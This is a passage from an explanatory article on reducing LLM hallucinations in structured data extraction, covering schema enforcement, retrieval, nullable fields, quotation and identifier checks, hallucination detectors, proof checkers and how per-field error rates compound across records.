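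An invalid output scores zero for all its values, so the second figure in each cell partly reflects the first. Dividing the second by the first gives a rough accuracy for valid outputs alone. For scanned documents, this is about 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% for Gemma 4, so Gemma's large lead there comes mainly from producing valid output more often. The benchmark's creators work for a company whose own model is among the 21, but that model came sixth overall, so there is little sign that they favoured it.

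*LLMStructBench* (2026) also scores validity and accuracy separately, and it found that changing the prompting strategy can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. A developer who tunes a prompt until every output is valid may therefore get more wrong values.

To test whether enforcement helps, Singh and colleagues repeated the meeting questions with the provider enforcing the schema. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of valid outputs rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, and the share of correct values rose from 23.7% to 27.0%. For GPT-5.4, the share of valid outputs fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, and the share of correct values fell from 18.0% to 17.3%. This test covered only 115 transcripts and three models. Strict mode didn't improve accuracy on the long documents in *ExtractBench*, where the best model's pass rate fell from 6.9% to 5.5%.

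## Which external checks reduce the remaining errors, and can any reach zero?

A check can catch a wrong value that the schema allows only if it uses information the schema doesn't contain, such as the source document, a catalogue of real identifiers or a second model's judgement. Some of these checks can eliminate one narrow kind of error, such as identifiers that don't exist, but none can guarantee that a model has read an invoice correctly.

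### Giving the model the documents

With retrieval, software searches a collection for documents relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use their text instead of its memory. This helps most with facts the model never learned or learned badly, but the search can return the wrong documents, and the model can misreport the right ones.

Some companies advertised retrieval as a complete solution. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its research tool for lawyers. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to that tool and two from Thomson Reuters, and graded the answers by hand (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. LexisNexis's promise covered only the citations, and a real citation can be attached to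 a false statement.

Models have improved since then, and recent error rates depend mostly on the task. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on documents generated from a database, so the right answer to every question was known in advance. Some were trap questions about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that one document leaves out, such as the payment method on an invoice.

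With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model made up answers to 1.19% of the trap questions, and other top models did so for 5–7%. The rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, it exceeded 10% for all 11 models that could handle that length.

A model can be good at finding facts and still make up answers when a fact is missing. Qwen3 235B got about 89% of all the questions right but made up answers to more than a fifth of the questions about missing facts. Roig also found that a temperature of zero, the usual advice for factual work, gave the best overall accuracy in only about 60% of cases. Most models made up fewer answers at higher temperatures.

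Some newer commercial models do very well on trap questions. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked 204 questions about a metric that the supplied document doesn't contain. In the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. A perfect score on 204 questions doesn't establish an error rate of zero, because a model with a true error rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of answering them all correctly.

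Error rates are also low when a model works from the results of database queries. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), most models never added a fact that the data didn't support, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet added one in about 4% of its findings. In some cases, a query of medical records had returned only part of a patient's medication list, and the models filled in other drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the same condition. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models in grid puzzles, chess and computer terminals, found a similar pattern. The best models made almost no mistakes about what they could currently see but still made some about what they had seen earlier.

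Summaries have higher error rates. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduced FaithJudge, which uses a language model to check whether summaries and answers are faithful to the supplied text. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports error rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B among selected models from 2024 and 2025.

### Real sources, unsupported claims

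Hallucination rates are highest for long answers that the model has to research itself. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and required a citation for each factual claim outside programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rate fell from 54% to 38%.

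A claim failed if its source didn't exist or was misidentified (a reference failure), or if the source didn't support it (a content failure). In one content failure, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper says that answers should not change over time. The table shows both kinds of failure for questions about research papers.

| | Reference failures | Content failures |
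|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of the reference failures but left many of the content failures. One reason is that the models often couldn't open the PDF of a paper they had found, so they described it without reading it. With search, Opus's error rate on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

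These percentages aren't comparable with the 17% to 33% for the legal tools, even though Fan and colleagues reused many of the same legal questions. Outside programming, they counted individual claims, while Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers. Fan and colleagues also chose topics that models know little about. A firm that supplies a one-page invoice should expect far fewer errors.

### Letting the model leave a field empty

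When the source doesn't contain a value, the easiest fix is a schema that allows null. An "other" option with a text field handles values that are in the source but not on the schema's list. For the invoice marked "paid by bank transfer", the model could then write "other" and "bank transfer", which would be both faithful and schema-valid.

Suppose 100 of a firm's 1,000 invoices don't mention a payment method. If the field must contain a value, the model will fill in an unsupported one on all 100. If the model may write null instead, and makes up values as often as the better models did on Roig's traps, it will fill in an unsupported value on about 5 to 7. The firm should also expect some new omissions, where the model writes null although the invoice gives the method.

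Without these options, developers sometimes tell the model to make something up. Under the prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, a model that can't fill a required field with no default value should use the first value on the schema's list, or "#" for free text. A reader can recognize "#" as a placeholder. But if "card" is the first payment method on the list, a model following this rule enters "card" for an invoice that gives no payment method, and a reader can't tell that from a real answer.

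Some benchmarks now reward models for correctly leaving fields empty. *ExtractBench*, the benchmark with the résumés, counts a value in a field that should be null as a hallucination, and counts omissions separately because they do a different kind of damage. A different benchmark from July 2026, also called *ExtractBench*, gives credit for a correct null and penalizes a value in a blank field. But if the document contains a value, a wrong answer and a null get the same score. A model therefore scores no worse for guessing a smudged invoice total than for returning null, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticize in ordinary tests.

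### Asking for a quotation

A schema can also require a quotation from the source beside each value. Ordinary software then searches the source for the exact quotation and rejects the value if the quotation is missing. Where possible, the software should also check that the quotation contains the value.

This catches values with no basis in the source. If an invoice doesn't mention payment, a model that writes "card" has to supply a supporting passage, and the search won't find any passage it invents. A developer could also build the mask from the invoice's text, so that the model can only write quotations that appear there.

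The search can't determine whether the passage supports the value. Suppose the invoice marked "paid by bank transfer" has a footer that reads "We also accept card payments". A model could answer "card" and quote the footer, and the answer would pass both tests. Magesh and colleagues found a real case in one of the Thomson Reuters tools, which stated that a court had recognized the "full intellectual property protection" of players in the online game Second Life. Those words are in the court's opinion, but the court was describing an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant.

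*EviBench* (2026), which tests models on product information with missing or conflicting evidence, has the same gap. Its hallucination rate counts citations of sources the model never received, but may not count citations of supplied sources that are irrelevant.

A word-for-word search also rejects some correct values. A scan may contain a misread letter that the model corrects, or a line break may split the passage. A value worked out from several places, such as the number of overdue items, has no single passage to quote. The search also doesn't help with a null that should have been a value, because a null has no passage to quote.

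There is little evidence on how many errors quotation checks remove. The system that Zeng and colleagues built for the reports on sustainable development prompts the model for a verbatim passage with every fact. A later step finds sentences about doubtful facts and shows them to the model again. Without that step, the share of extracted facts that matched the experts' list fell from 34.8% to 28.5%, and the share of the experts' facts that the system found fell from 39.0% to 22.3%. Showing the model the evidence again therefore helped, but about two-thirds of the facts that the full system extracted still didn't match the experts' list.

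A few lines of code can compare fields in ways that JSON Schema can't. For example, they can check that the items on an invoice add up to its total, which would catch a total of 1,200 where the items come to 120. But checking sums won't detect that a model has swapped the billing and delivery addresses.

### Looking up identifiers

Many values are identifiers, such as product numbers, package names or medical codes. Software can look each one up in the official catalogue and reject any that aren't listed. For the software packages that Churilov studied, this check would catch every invented name that nobody had since registered.

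Checking code against a catalogue can catch only the kinds of made-up items that the catalogue lists. In the programming part of *HalluHard*, models made up functions more often than packages. One of its examples is `read_jsonl`, a plausible function that the Python package pandas doesn't have. This code would pass a search of the package registry because pandas is a real package.

A lookup also misses an identifier that is real but wrong, which is a serious problem when most of the possible codes are in use. LinkML's *Anti-Hallucination Guardrails*, a guide to a tool for checking data against ontologies, recommends asking the model for both the identifier and its official name. The tool then checks that the identifier exists, that it belongs to the permitted group of terms, and that the name matches the official one. In the guide's example, a model pairs GO:0005515, an identifier from the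 Gene Ontology (a catalogue of what genes do), with the name "DNA binding". The official name is "protein binding", so the tool rejects the pair.

The hospital codes mentioned earlier illustrate what each check adds. Suppose a doctor's note describes type 2 diabetes without complications, which should be coded as E11.9.

| The model writes | Does the code exist? | Does the name match? | Is it right? |
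|---|---|---|---|
| E11.9, type 2 diabetes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E19.9, type 2 diabetes | No | No | No |
| E10.9, type 2 diabetes | Yes | No | No |
| E10.9, type 1 diabetes | Yes | Yes | No |

A simple lookup catches only the error in the second row. Pairing the code with its name also catches the third, where the model understood the note but got one digit wrong. In the last row, the model misread the note, and its answer passes because the code and the name match. To catch that error, someone has to compare the answer with the note.

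The LinkML guide states that pairing an identifier with its official name "dramatically reduces hallucinations" because a model has to get two connected facts right at once. This is plausible for wrong identifiers, but the guide gives no measurements. Requiring an exact match to the official name will presumably also reject some correct answers that use a synonym.

### Replacing what doesn't fit

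When a check rejects an item, the developer has to decide what to do with it. If the model names a relation that isn't on the permitted list, Zeng and colleagues give it the supporting passage and ask for the closest permitted relation. They discard the fact if the model answers that none fits or again names a relation that isn't on the list. They prefer losing facts to keeping invalid ones, because later steps train on the results.

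Asking the model for the closest permitted value, like masking, works well when a value only needs renaming, but it can turn a true statement into a false one when the schema lacks the concept. If the firm's software asked for the closest permitted match to "bank transfer", the model might well return "card". The record would then pass every later schema check, and the evidence of the error would be lost.

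The category check described earlier can also introduce errors, because it permits only relations from the category the model originally chose. If the model files a correct "locatedIn" under "Quantitative", the software offers it only quantitative relations, such as "hasValue" and "hasUnit", so the model must either drop the true fact or replace it with a false one.

After the replacement, the software checks that the new relation is on the list, but not that the passage supports it. Zeng and colleagues tested their system with several components removed, but not this step, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. A safer design would keep the original wording next to the replacement and send doubtful cases to a person.

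### Can software detect hallucinations in general?

Each check described so far looks for a particular kind of mistake. A general detector would determine whether any given model hallucinates. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied when such a detector is possible, using a version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, described earlier.

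The language is now the set of true statements, and the adversary also picks a model, represented by the set of statements it can produce. The detector receives the true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each example, it outputs a verdict on whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its verdicts are correct.

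Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed on a list of languages exactly when a learner can identify the adversary's language from true examples alone. Gold and Angluin showed that such identification is usually impossible.

The earlier example with integers shows why. Suppose the model can produce any integer, and the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the language starts at 0, the model hallucinates because it can produce −1, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination. The adversary then moves the starting point down by one, waits for the next report, and repeats this forever. Over the whole infinite sequence, the adversary reveals every integer, so the language is all the integers and the model never hallucinates, but the detector reports a hallucination infinitely often.

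(The example in the paper itself doesn't work. It uses the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and Karbasi and colleagues state that no detector succeeds on this list. But a detector can take the greatest common divisor of the examples so far, which eventually identifies the language. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.)

However, Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection succeeds for every countable list if the detector is also given false statements labelled as false, because it then only has to check whether the model would produce any of them. They take this result as support for training detectors on mistakes that experts have labelled.

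That support is fairly weak, because the proof assumes that the detector is eventually given every false statement. Until it receives one that the model would produce, it classifies the model as not hallucinating, and that result is never final because the next example could change it.

The impossibility result is also limited because it concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, while a firm wants to know whether one particular record is right. The detector in that result can only use the examples it receives, whereas someone who compares a record that says "card" with an invoice marked "paid by bank transfer" can see the error immediately.

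### How well detectors work in practice

Real detectors check individual answers against the supplied text, and they miss many errors. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists five methods as of March 2026. The best, RT4CHART, caught 72% of the answers that contained a hallucination, but about one in six of the answers it flagged contained none. A detector from Vectara raised no false alarms but caught only 27%. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement between several answers from the same model, caught 14%.

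A second language model can also check the first. It can use different information, for example by searching the web, so Xu and colleagues' corollary about models correcting themselves is no obstacle in practice. Labelled mistakes seem to help here too. FaithJudge shows its judging model hallucinations that people have marked, which substantially improved its judgements.

Fan and colleagues compared their own judge, a model that searches the web and reads the cited sources in full, with two postgraduate students on just over 120 claims. The judge agreed with the students' joint verdict on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judge is accurate enough to distinguish a model that hallucinates in 30% of cases from one that hallucinates in 60%. But it disagrees with people on about one claim in eight, so it can't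 be used to show that a system's error rate is below 1%.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a model gets 5% of values wrong and a judge misses a fifth of those errors. Then 1% of the values are wrong and undetected. A second judge with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.2% if its misses were independent of the first judge's, but they probably aren't, because a subtle error is hard for both to catch. Models also make some of the same mistakes. All five of Churilov's models invented some of the same package names, so if one had checked another's code, it might well have approved those names.

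A judge can also get worse if it learns from its own verdicts. The system by Zeng and colleagues includes a program that scores how plausible each fact is and then trains on the facts with high scores. With repeated training, the share of accepted facts that were correct rose from 29% to 37% over five rounds, then fell to 28% by the ninth. The researchers normally stop after four rounds.

### Where zero is possible

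The error rate can reach exactly zero when the model doesn't write the value. Suppose the firm keeps a verified table of its suppliers and their bank accounts. The model reads the invoice and picks a supplier, and ordinary software copies the account number from the table. Barring a bug in the software, the account number will always match the table.

The guarantee covers only the copying of the account number. The model can still misread which supplier is meant and pick the wrong row. If the table lists two suppliers with nearly the same name, the firm may pay the wrong one, using that company's correct account number. The table may also be out of date, so the firm still depends on whoever maintains it.

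A proof checker is a more powerful version of the same idea. It is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, and it is sound if it never accepts an invalid proof. If the system shows people only what a sound checker has accepted, every statement they see follows from the axioms, however many invalid proofs the model produces. This meets the fourth meaning of "eliminate", no error among the questions answered, and the system declines to answer whenever it fails to find a proof.

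The checker tests the formal statement, which may not mean what the user intended. For example, a developer might want proof that a program sorts lists, and a model might translate this into the formal statement "the program's output is always in order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, because an empty list is never out of order. The checker would correctly accept the proof, even though the program is useless. The formal statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

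In both cases the guarantee begins only after a person or model has translated ordinary language into a row number or a formula. No sound checker exists for that translation, because a checker would need a precise version of what the person meant, and producing that version is the task being checked. A person can review the translation, often much faster than redoing the work. Checking that the software picked the right supplier takes seconds, and a formal statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

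### How small error rates add up

An error rate that looks small for one field can be large for a whole record. If each of n fields has an error rate of e, and the errors are independent, the share of records with at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)^n

This formula also gave the 18% figure for the query with 20 column references. The table applies it to records with 20 fields and records with 369 fields, the size of the financial reports in the first *ExtractBench*.

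| Error rate per field | Records with an error, 20 fields | Records with an error, 369 fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 31% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% |

Errors often aren't independent. A blurred scan may spoil several fields at once, and Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a conversation's first turn came up again later. If errors always occurred together, only 1% of the 20-field records would contain an error. If no record ever had more than one, 20% would. The 18% figure is therefore close to the worst case.

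The same thing happens in prose. According to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in OpenAI's tests, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Longer answers are riskier for the same reason. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, the legal tool with the highest hallucination rate also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 and 175 for the other two.

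To keep errors out of 99% of its 20-field records, a firm would need an error rate of about 0.05% per field, assuming errors in different fields are independent. If a clerk compared 1,000 fields with the original invoices and found no mistakes, the true rate could still easily be 0.2%. The clerk would need to check about 6,000 fields without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.05%.
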